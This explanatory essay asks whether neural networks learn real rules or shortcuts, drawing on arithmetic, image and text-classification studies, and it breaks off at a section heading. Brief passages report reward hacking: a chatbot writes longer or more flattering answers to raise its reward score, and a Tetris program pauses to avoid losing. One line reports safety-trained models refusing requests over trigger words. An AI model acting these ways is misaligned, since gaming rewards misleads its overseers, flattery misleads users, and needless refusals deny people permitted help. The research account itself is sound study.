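# Whether neural networks learn algorithms or shortcuts: the evidence from arithmetic

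## Neural networks, arithmetic and the question

A neural network is a computer program that learns a skill from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are neural networks, and addition is one of many skills they learn in training. When such a network answers 347 + 256 with 603, it may have learned the rule for addition, which gives the right sum for any two numbers, or a shortcut that resembles the rule on the sums people have tried. Even a thousand more right answers may not show which it learned.

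The philosopher Saul Kripke described a version of this problem in 1982, in his interpretation of Ludwig Wittgenstein. He imagined a person who has never added numbers as large as 57, and defined a function, "quus", that equals the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and equals 5 otherwise. Every sum this person has done fits quus as well as it fits plus. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply this argument to language models. They argue that a finite record of right answers does not by itself establish that a model has learned the rule for new cases.

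Quus is a philosopher's invention, but there are more ordinary ways for a network to give correct sums without having learned the rule for addition. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes the simplest contrast, between a small network that stores a kind of lookup table of the number pairs in its training data and one with a procedure that works for every pair. Many partial rules fall between these two and give correct answers for most sums but not all.

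Better scores have not settled the question. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten language models on 220 problems, with sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers of up to 20 digits. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, got 217 right, and its three errors were all on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. That is far beyond what most people could do with pencil and paper. But the test covers only a sample of problems, and long addition, done correctly, works for numbers of any length.

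### Long addition, column by column

The school method of adding two numbers is to write one under the other, with units under units and tens under tens, and add the columns from right to left. If a column adds up to ten or more, the last digit of the total goes into the answer and a one, the carry, is added to the next column.

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
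| Units | 7 + 6 | 0 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Tens | 4 + 5 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 3 + 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

In 347 + 256, the units digits add up to 13, which creates a carry regardless of the other columns. The tens digits add up to 9, so that column produces a carry only if it receives one. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so the incoming carry raises the total to 6 and goes no further. A column that creates a carry, together with the columns directly to its left that pass it on, forms what *Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants* (2008) calls a carry-propagation chain. The chain here consists of two columns, the units and the tens.

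Each step of column addition needs only two digits and the incoming carry, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases. Shintani (2026) points out in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* that sums of two-digit numbers already contain all of them. Numbers of any length can therefore be added by applying a 200-entry table to each column in turn.

The hard part of addition is that a carry can affect digits far to its left. For example, 347 + 252 is 599, but 347 + 253 is 600, so adding one more changes all three digits of the answer. In such sums, the hundreds digit depends on the units digits.

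Random sums seldom require a carry to pass through many columns. *Minimizing the number of carries in addition* (Alon, 2012) gives the chance that two random digits produce a carry in base *b* as (*b* − 1)/2*b*, which is 45% in base ten. Two random digits add up to exactly 9, and so pass on an incoming carry, 10% of the time. A given column therefore creates a carry that the next one passes on in 4.5% of cases, and each further link in the chain is ten times rarer. For binary numbers, *The carry propagation of the successor function* (2019) cites the known result that the average carry length grows only as the logarithm of the number of digits. A test made of random sums is therefore a poor measure of how a network handles long carries, unless the test is very large or its designers add such cases on purpose.

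### Training and testing

In their university textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe a neural network as a web of small computing units. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights and outputs a single number. A training program gives the network an example, compares its output with the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely next time. It repeats this for thousands or billions of examples. The program never needs to give the network a rule, because it only corrects the mismatch between output and answer.

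To find out what the network has learned, researchers test it on examples kept out of training. They might take all 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, train on a random four-fifths and test on the rest. This is called an in-distribution test, or an i.i.d. test (for "independent and identically distributed"), because the test sums are new but come from the same source as the training sums. A network that has only stored its training examples will fail, because it has no stored answer for a new pair.

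In-distribution tests catch fewer faults than they may seem to. One faulty method of addition carries into a column only when the two digits directly to its right add up to at least ten by themselves. For 347 + 256 it gives 503 instead of 603, because the tens digits add up to 9 and the method ignores the carry from the units when deciding whether to carry into the hundreds. Yet it gives the right answer for 91% of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 999. A version that looks two columns to the right is wrong on fewer than one such sum in 200, so a modest in-distribution test could easily miss the fault. Researchers call this sort of rule a shortcut because it works on test data resembling the training data but fails under conditions where the intended rule would still work.

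The method that looks one column to the right does worse on longer numbers, and is correct on only about 40% of pairs of random twenty-digit numbers. Testing a network on examples that differ systematically from its training examples is called out-of-distribution testing. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, separates two ways in which data can shift. The relation between input and answer may change, or the inputs may change while the right answer to any given input stays the same. Longer sums are a fair test because they are the second kind of shift. As Barman and colleagues put it, more digits change the size of the input and leave the rule alone. A network that applies the rule should in principle also work on sums longer than those it was trained on, though it may make more mistakes on them, as people do.

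The two sorts of test are hard to tell apart for large language models. These models are trained largely on internet text, and *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization* (Ito, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) notes that it is difficult to tell which problems such text has trained a model to solve. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) argues that the range of possible inputs is so vast that checking whether test and training data share a distribution is arguably pointless. Arithmetic reduces this difficulty but does not remove it. Two random twenty-digit numbers have almost certainly never appeared together in any text, so a model cannot have memorised their sum, but only its developer could say how many other twenty-digit sums it was trained on.

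### How a language model reads and writes a sum

A language model's basic operation is to assign a probability to every possible next token, given a stretch of text. A token is the unit of text the model reads and writes, and in English it is often a whole word. Models differ in how they split numbers into tokens, and Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found both of the common schemes among models released in 2025. GPT-5 splits a run of digits into groups of three from the left, so 347 is one token. Gemini 2.5 Pro appears to treat each digit as a separate token, so 347 is three. Grouping from the left can misalign the digits of numbers being added. For example, 1347 becomes 134 followed by 7, while 256 stays in one piece, so their ones, tens and hundreds digits do not line up.

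Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, usually 12 to 96 or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Each layer contains an attention step, which brings information from one position to another. In its simplest form, attention replaces the vector at each position with a weighted average of the vectors there and at all earlier positions, and the network computes new weights for every input. Attention lets the network use the 7 of 347 and the 6 of 256 in one calculation, even though they are apart in the text. Another step in the layer then processes each position separately.

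A forward pass is one run through the whole stack of layers, and it produces one output token. The program appends this token to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the answer is complete. Because the number of layers is fixed, the maximum number of successive steps in a forward pass is the same whether the sum is easy or hard.

Long addition, as taught in school, starts with the units, but a model that writes 603 one digit at a time from left to right starts with the 6. The pass that produces the 6 must already account for a carry that starts in the units column. If the model writes three digits per token, it must compute the whole answer in a single pass.

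A model can get around this limit with chain of thought, which means writing out intermediate steps before its answer. For instance, it may write that 7 and 6 make 13, so the last digit is 3 and a 1 carries over. Later forward passes can then use the written carry instead of computing it internally. Jurafsky and Martin report that developers now train models to produce such steps by default. A correct sum from a current chatbot may therefore take dozens or hundreds of forward passes, and an experiment that forbids written steps measures a different ability from one that allows them.

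### Why researchers use arithmetic

The rule for addition is completely known, and a few lines of code can check any answer. For most tasks, the right rule is hard to state. Nobody can write down the exact rule for deciding whether a photograph shows a cow, for example, so a dispute over whether a network has learned that rule has no agreed definition to start from.

The supply of problems is also unlimited, and over a small range a researcher can list them all. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, so a researcher who trains a network from scratch can list every pair in its training set and know which sums are new to it. Researchers can't be certain of this with models trained on internet text, which is one reason so much of the evidence comes from small networks.

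An experimenter can vary one source of difficulty in arithmetic while holding the others fixed. Shintani tests a network on 49 + 07 and then on 049 + 007, which changes only the layout of the sum. The benchmark in *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) varies the length of the numbers from three to six digits and, independently, the number of operations from two to six. It keeps an expression's operators and brackets fixed while substituting longer or shorter numbers. Such control matters because the label "out-of-distribution" does not identify what changed, a point that *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes about its own field. A drop in accuracy on longer sums might come from the carries or from digits in unfamiliar positions, and only a controlled comparison can separate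 the two.

There are several correct ways to add. To get 603 from 347 + 256, someone can work from the right with carries, add hundreds, tens and units separately and combine 500, 90 and 13, or move 3 from 256 to 347 and add 350 to 253. A network might use one of these methods or one that no school teaches, and Ito and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a model would follow the textbook steps at all. Each method has its own intermediate results, so researchers can look for those results inside the network or in the steps it writes out. What they would have to find before they could say that a network has learned an algorithm is a separate question.

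The same exactness limits how far the findings apply to other tasks. People mostly use neural networks for work that has no exact rule, such as summarising a letter or recognising a face, where a good approximation is enough. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that matching patterns suits the everyday problems that people and language models tend to face, and counts arithmetic among the tasks that require more abstraction and where failures to generalise are frequent. Bie and colleagues call arithmetic a "convenient probe" of how AI systems fail, but grant that it is "just an example". A network that mishandles carries may still summarise a contract well, because small errors matter less in a summary. Perfect addition may also depend on training with millions of sums whose answers are certain, and few other tasks can supply such data.

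## What a shortcut is

The faulty carry method described above, which looks only one column to the right, does well on short sums and badly on long ones. Researchers had long studied such rules under separate names, such as "dataset bias" and "the Clever Hans effect". In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped them as shortcuts and defined them by which tests they pass and fail.

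### Four sets of decision rules

A decision rule is any way of assigning outputs to inputs, such as a category to every image. Geirhos and colleagues arrange decision rules in four sets, each inside the one before:

1. all possible rules, including useless ones
2. rules that give the right outputs for the training data
3. rules that also pass an in-distribution test
4. the intended solution, which also works on data that differ systematically from the training data

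Shortcuts are the rules in set 3 that are not also in set 4.

Their example is a small experiment with images of 200 × 200 pixels, each showing a star or a moon. Half of the 4,000 training images show a star, always in the top right or bottom left quarter. The other half show a moon, always in the top left or bottom right. People would normally tell the two apart by shape, but location works equally well on these images. So does size, because the moons contain fewer white pixels than the stars.

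The researchers trained a fully connected network, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the layer before it. It classified 100% of the training images correctly. But it had learned to classify shapes by their location, so it scored 51.0%, about what guessing would give, on 2,000 images with stars and moons at random positions.

The table works out how five possible rules would do on this task.

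| Rule | Training images | New images, usual positions | Random positions | Usual positions, random sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Recall the training images, otherwise guess | 100% | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Go by location | 100% | 100% | about 50% | 100% |
| Count white pixels | 100% | 100% | 100% | unreliable |
| Go by shape | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

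Testing a network on random positions shows whether it relies on location, but not whether it relies on pixel count. Passing one out-of-distribution test therefore rules out only the shortcuts that would fail that test. Similarly, a network may add long random numbers correctly and still fail on long chains of carries.

A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, scored 100% on both the training images and those with random positions. Both networks had the same training data, so the difference came from their architecture, one of several influences covered in the next section. The convolutional network may not have used shape, since counting white pixels would also have given 100%.

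### Four cases from images and text

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% were labeled "pneumonia", and the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% were. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The network reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the new X-rays from the original two institutions.

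A separate network, trained to tell which hospital an X-ray came from, was right more than 99.9% of the time for both hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an X-ray were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

The best evidence that the pneumonia network used this information comes from a further experiment, in which the team varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two institutions. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at each, a network scored 0.739 on new X-rays from those institutions and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the other, the score at those two institutions rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The Indiana scores are imprecise because that collection had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

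Geirhos and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they say this system made reasonably good predictions without learning much about pneumonia. When Zech and colleagues tested the original network on one institution at a time, so that recognising the hospital didn't help, it still scored 0.805 and 0.733. Some of that performance may come from other clues, such as which department took the X-ray, but a network can combine a shortcut with a partly correct rule.

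A shortcut can also rest on a real property of the object, unlike hospital tokens, which have nothing to do with lungs. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed them to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the shape accounted for 95.9% of people's answers and 22.1% of those from ResNet-50, a widely used network.

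Texture alone is nearly enough to classify ImageNet photographs. A network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of them. The team then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture was no longer a useful clue. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose shape 81% of the time. A cat with elephant skin has no correct label, though, and the researchers told the participants there was no right or wrong answer. The experiment measures which clue is preferred, and texture counts as a shortcut only if the aim is to recognise objects roughly as people do.

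Language models can pick up clues from single words. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) introduced a test in which the test-taker reads a claim and a reason, then chooses which of two statements connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right choice is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, scored up to 77%, three points below the average for untrained people.

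Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, doubted that BERT knew enough about the world to do so well. They trained it on the two candidate statements alone, without the claim or the reason, and it reached 71% accuracy. Certain words predicted the right answer. For example, only one candidate contained "not" in 64% of the items, and that candidate was right 61% of the time. Niven and Kao then added a copy of every item with the claim negated and the right answer switched, so that each word appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%.

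The word "not" cannot explain the whole result. In the test portion of the data it pointed to the right answer only 52% of the time, and BERT relied on it less than simpler models did, because it also used subtler combinations of words. BERT also had just 1,210 training examples. The test's creators had already tried adding mirrored items to the training data, and their models then did no better than guessing. They took this as a sign that the task "cannot be solved by simply looking at the occurring words or phrases". Niven and Kao's results suggest instead that the mirrored items removed the word clues and the models had learned nothing else.

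In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were using a shortcut and built a test on which it would fail. They studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor". A model could get this right just by checking that every word of the first sentence occurs in the second. But the same check gives the wrong answer when the second sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words but doesn't imply the first. In MNLI, a standard training set for the task, 2,158 examples support this shortcut and only 261 contradict it.

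The HANS test set contains 30,000 sentence pairs. Word overlap leads to the right answer in half of them and to the wrong answer in the rest. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were nearly always right on the first half but scored below 10% in most cases on the second. Guessing would give 50%, so the models were consistently applying a wrong rule. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", although other research had found that it can tell subjects from objects. People recruited online scored 76% and were about as accurate on the misleading pairs as on the others.

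### How shortcuts differ from related failures

*Overfitting* means learning a rule that fits the training examples but fails on new examples from the same source. In-distribution tests can therefore reveal overfitting, but not a shortcut. Zech and colleagues scored their network only on X-rays kept out of training, and stopped training once performance on a separate set of X-rays no longer improved. Overfitting therefore does not explain why their network did worse in Indiana.

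*Memorisation* means storing the answers to particular examples. A shortcut also produces answers to new examples, many of them correct. The difference is harder to see when the test questions were in the model's training data. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues in which models scored higher on public mathematics tests than on equivalent unpublished questions. New questions of the same kind are a good check for memorisation, but a shortcut would work on those too.

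*Adversarial examples* are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, to make a network give a wrong answer. A shortcut can fail without any attacker, as when a network trained on one hospital's X-rays receives X-rays from another city. Adversarial examples and shortcuts overlap because many attacks alter patterns the network relies on. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes these attacks from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights.

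*Reward hacking* means earning a high score through behaviour that the designers did not want. Geirhos and colleagues mention a Tetris program that paused the game to avoid losing. The scoring was at fault because a paused game is never lost. The pneumonia labels, by contrast, rewarded the right diagnosis, but the shortcut led to mistakes on new patients.

Shortcuts and reward hacking can occur together in chatbots. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use it to score a chatbot during training. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes how a reward model can learn the shortcut of favouring length or an agreeable tone, because the answers people preferred often had those qualities. A chatbot that then writes longer or more flattering answers to raise its score is hacking the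 reward.

### Clever Hans and Morgan's Canon

In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to small, unintended movements by people who knew the answer. When the questioner did not know the answer, the horse usually failed.

Psychologists call learning a shortcut "unintended cue learning". Geirhos and colleagues retell a researcher's recollection of rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, although rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent skill disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. Geirhos and colleagues also compare shortcuts with what education researchers call surface learning. A student who learns a book by heart may do well in a multiple-choice exam but badly on essay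 questions.

People often credit animals with human-like thinking on too little evidence. To guard against this, the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's Canon, that researchers should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a simpler one would account for it. Geirhos and colleagues adapt the rule to machine learning, arguing that researchers should not credit a network with a high-level ability if shortcut learning can adequately explain its results.

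Morgan's Canon is advice about the burden of proof, and does not show that a network uses a shortcut. It favours the simpler explanation only when that explanation adequately accounts for the network's performance. BERT scored 71% when given only the candidate statements, close to the 77% it scored with the full input, so word clues are a good explanation of its performance. The one-column carry method would get about 40% of twenty-digit sums right, so it cannot explain a model that gets nearly all of them right. A sceptic would have to propose a better partial rule, and experimenters could then look for sums on which that rule fails.

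### Methods for detecting shortcuts

A simple first check is to remove information that the task requires. If a model can still answer, the data contain clues that make the task easier than it looks. For example, models have answered questions about a film without access to it. This shows that the clues exist, but not that a model given the full input depends on them. Niven and Kao also needed the mirrored items to find out whether BERT had learned anything beyond word clues.

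A test on data that differ from the training data comes closer to the definition of a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues say a good test of this kind needs a clear shift in the data, a well-defined right answer and a task that most current models struggle with. The last condition helps researchers measure progress, but because it favors tasks that models often fail, high failure rates on these tests do not show how common shortcuts are in general.

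The pattern of errors often matters more than the score. A low score may only mean that the problems are hard, as HANS was for many people. McCoy and colleagues could identify the word-overlap rule because it predicted which half of the problems the models would get wrong. An experimenter can likewise work out which wrong digits a faulty carry rule would produce in a sum, and check whether the network writes them.

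Researchers can also edit a single feature of an input and check whether the answer changes. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this for text. One language model proposes surface patterns, and a statistical test keeps those that correlate with a particular label. In the MNLI dataset, for example, the word "never" correlates with the label "contradiction", but this does not establish that a model trained on MNLI uses the word. A language model therefore rewrites examples to remove a pattern while preserving their meaning, and the researchers measure how the classifier's answer changes.

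The method checked ten patterns and found that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, relied on six. When tested on classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative, the method found no patterns that they used. It can only find patterns that a language model proposes, and a rewritten sentence may also differ from the original in unintended ways. Arithmetic largely avoids the second problem because changing 347 + 252 to 347 + 253 alters only one digit, and the new answer is certain.

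### Objections to the definition

Geirhos and colleagues grant that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". In their training images, location and shape predict the label equally well, so nothing in the data makes shape the right rule. Someone who wanted to sort the pictures by location would call shape the shortcut. This ambiguity matters less for addition, because everyone agrees on the right answer to every problem. A network that gives the right sum for all numbers is not using a shortcut, even if its method is strange.

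Shortcuts are harder to identify in some medical cases, because a rule may keep working for an unwanted reason. Zech and colleagues point out that a network could learn to associate pneumonia with portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too ill to move. The association may hold at many hospitals, so tests at new ones might not expose the rule, but it would tell doctors little. A network might also detect collapsed lungs by the chest tubes used to treat them, and so miss untreated patients. Whether a rule counts as a shortcut therefore depends on the conditions in which people want it to work.

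If animals and students take shortcuts too, then shortcuts are not a defect peculiar to neural networks, and finding one does not prove that a learner understands nothing. A student who has memorised some dates may still understand the causes of a war. But a shortcut is no more reliable because animals and students also use it.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) challenged the assumption that clues people cannot see must be flukes. They slightly altered photographs from ten categories until a standard network misclassified each one. For example, a picture might still look like a dog to people, but the network would classify it as a cat. They labelled that picture "cat" and trained a new network on thousands of pictures made this way, all of which look mislabelled to people.

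The new network scored 63.3% on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The wrong labels in that version were random. In a stricter version, all pictures from one category received the same wrong label, so anything visible in them pointed to the wrong answer, but the network still scored 43.7%. The invisible patterns must therefore carry real information about ordinary photographs.

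Later papers dispute how useful these patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if they were as useful as natural image features, a network could also learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) finds that some of the patterns are connected to features people would recognise and others are artefacts of the dataset.

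The definition covers all this, because a shortcut can be meaningful or invisible. A rule based on these patterns is a shortcut if it fails when tiny changes to a picture of a dog destroy them, since the picture still shows a dog. But a feature isn't evidence of a shortcut just because it looks odd to people. Likewise, finding nothing that resembles columns and carries inside a network that adds doesn't show that the network uses a shortcut.

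### Shortcuts in large language models

Most of the classic language cases involve models trained on one dataset for one task. When Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT this way, using MNLI and the standard method, it still relied on the old shortcuts of word overlap and negation. Correcting for the patterns their own method found raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.58 percentage points.

By 2024, larger models had largely overcome BERT's extreme failure on misleading word overlap. *Lost in Inference* (2024) notes that no leading model could solve the misleading HANS examples when the test appeared. *First Heuristic Then Rational* (2024) added distractors to reasoning problems, including some designed to mislead a model that relies on word overlap. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 98.7% to 94.0% on artificial problems and from 85.5% to 84.2% on school mathematics problems. The older GPT-3.5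 fell from 81.6% to 64.5% on the school problems. These scores are not directly comparable with HANS results because the problems differ, but GPT-4 did not fail nearly as badly as BERT had.

Milder forms of shortcut learning have persisted. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to do better at inferences about metaphors when the two sentences being compared shared more words. This is only a correlation, and pairs with less overlap also tended to have longer sentences. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) describes safety-trained models that refuse requests because of trigger words or formatting.

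*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted all the nouns from inference problems, which removes much of what a reader needs to answer them. On MNLI, a RoBERTa model trained for the task kept 72% of its accuracy above chance, while GPT-4o (2024) kept 56%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%. That suggests the large models rely less on leftover clues, but on RTE, another inference test, RoBERTa kept only 19% and GPT-4o kept 48%. Verbs and words like "not" also carry meaning, so some of the remaining accuracy may not come from shortcuts.

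*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* cites a 2025 study in which de Leeuw and colleagues gave language models arithmetic problems in an unfamiliar system of symbols. The models tended to fall back on associations they had already learned instead of reasoning abstractly with the new symbols. People who can add would probably also stumble if familiar signs changed meaning. The result suggests that the models' skill depends partly on familiar notation, but it doesn't show how they add in the usual notation.

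## Why training finds shortcuts and what reduces them

Training error cannot distinguish between two rules that fit the training examples equally well. But in the experiment with stars and moons, the fully connected network learned to use location and the convolutional network did not. A network's inductive bias is whatever leads it to learn one solution rather than others that fit the data equally well. It comes from the architecture, the data, the objective (the quantity that training minimises) and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights).

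### Many rules fit the same data

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many different networks that do equally well on an in-distribution test. They illustrate the problem with a standard model of an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. Setting β to 0.3 and *D* to 10 gives a rate of 0.2, and so does setting β to 0.45 and *D* to 4, so both settings fit early case counts equally well. But at the peak of the epidemic, about 30% of the population is infected at once under the first setting and about 12% under the second.

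To look for the same problem in neural networks, the team trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

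The team also trained 100 versions of BERT to rate how similar two sentences are. All did about equally well on the standard test, but the correlation between their gender-profession associations and US employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The same training recipe can produce networks that rely on a shortcut to very different degrees. Likewise, training one network that handles carries correctly is weak evidence that the next training run will produce a network that does the same.

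Underspecification explains why a model can score well in-distribution without learning the intended rule, but not why training so often ends in a shortcut. A random choice among the solutions that fit the training data would sometimes pick the intended rule.

### Simple features win

Training finds shortcuts partly because it favours simple features. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured this preference on artificial data in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Each example was a list of 50 numbers and belonged to one of two classes. The first number was negative for one class and positive for the other, so a single cut-off separated them. For each of the other 49 numbers, the classes alternated across five bands of values, so separating them took four cut-offs. Any one of the 50 numbers was enough to classify every example.

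The researchers then shuffled the values of a feature among the examples, so that it no longer carried information about the class. The trained networks did no better than guessing when the simple feature was shuffled, but their accuracy did not change when all the banded features were. This held even with 249 banded features and one simple feature. When the researchers removed the simple feature from the training data, the networks learned the banded ones and reached 100% accuracy, so the banded features had not been too hard to learn.

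A version with images gave the same result. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with 0 always above a car and 1 always above a truck. Four standard networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

The networks still relied on the simple feature when it was less accurate than the others. Shah and colleagues added noise to it so that it could correctly classify only 95% of examples, while each of the other features, now with seven bands, could still classify all of them. The networks used only the noisy feature and scored 94% to 95% on new examples. They had classified over 98% of their training examples correctly, so they had probably memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning a better feature.

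These datasets make the contrast between simple and complex features unusually sharp, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their findings apply more widely. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later defined the bias rigorously and established it for networks with one layer between input and output.

A shortcut can be as small as one pixel. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, changed one pixel in each training image of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, using the same position and colour for every image in a category. A network trained on these images classified 15.6% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 94.0% after normal training and 10% for guessing. Even a network that had already learned from the normal photographs switched to relying on the pixel when its training continued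 on the altered ones.

### How one feature starves another

*Gradient starvation* can produce this preference. The gradient specifies how to change each weight to reduce the error, and it shrinks as the error shrinks. Once the network has removed most of the error using one feature, little gradient remains for learning another.

A logistic model with two features shows the arithmetic. It adds up the features, each multiplied by a weight, to get a score *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. For an example whose right class is the positive one, the model gives the right answer a probability of *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)). Each update then adds

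learning rate × *x* × (1 − *p*)

to the weight of a feature with value *x*. Both weights share the factor 1 − *p*, which is the remaining error.

Suppose the strong feature always has the value 3 and the weak one the value 1, both weights start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. The table shows how the weak feature's weight changes when the model has both features and when it has only the weak one.

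| Updates | Weak feature's weight, both present | Remaining error, both present | Weak feature's weight, alone | Remaining error, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 2.19 | 0.10 |

The weak feature is equally informative in both cases, but after 100 updates its weight is just over a fifth as large if the strong feature is present. The strong feature's weight is then 1.38. If the strong feature now points to the wrong class and the weak feature still points to the right class, the score is about −3.7, and the model gives the wrong answer a probability of about 98%.

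*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a related case, in which a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proved, for a simplified model of a wide network with two features, that strengthening the stronger feature weakens the network's final response to the other. The 2020 paper gives the example of a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network that follows the arrows makes no mistakes on the book's games, so it has no errors left to learn chess from.

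Partial carry rules leave similarly little error, because they fail on only a small share of short sums.

Starvation can also be useful when the strong feature is the intended one, because it keeps the network from learning weaker patterns that would cause overfitting.

### Giving rare cases more weight

The most direct remedy is to give more weight to the examples on which the shortcut fails. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land. Most birds in the 4,795 training images had the matching background, and only 56 images showed a waterbird on land. A network could therefore classify most of them correctly from the background alone.

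Standard training minimises the average error, and those 56 images contribute little to it. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the error of whichever group has the highest error. The training program keeps a weight for each of the four combinations of bird and background, and raises a group's weight when its error is high. A simpler alternative is to draw training examples from all groups equally often.

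The table gives accuracy on the worst group for Waterbirds and two other tasks. The CelebA task is to tell blond hair from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and blond men are rare. In MNLI, the misleading clue is the link between words such as "never" and the label "contradiction".

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
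| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

On Waterbirds, group DRO lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5%. It also needed strong regularisation, meaning limits that stop a network from fitting its training data perfectly. Without these limits, a large network can memorise the 56 awkward images, leaving no training error to minimise in any group. With only the usual mild limits, group DRO and standard training both scored 41.1% on CelebA.

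A greater limitation is that someone must already know the shortcut and label every training example by group. This can be expensive or impossible for photographs, but it is easy for addition because a short program can measure the longest chain of carries in each sum and select more sums with rare chain lengths.

### Retraining only the last layer

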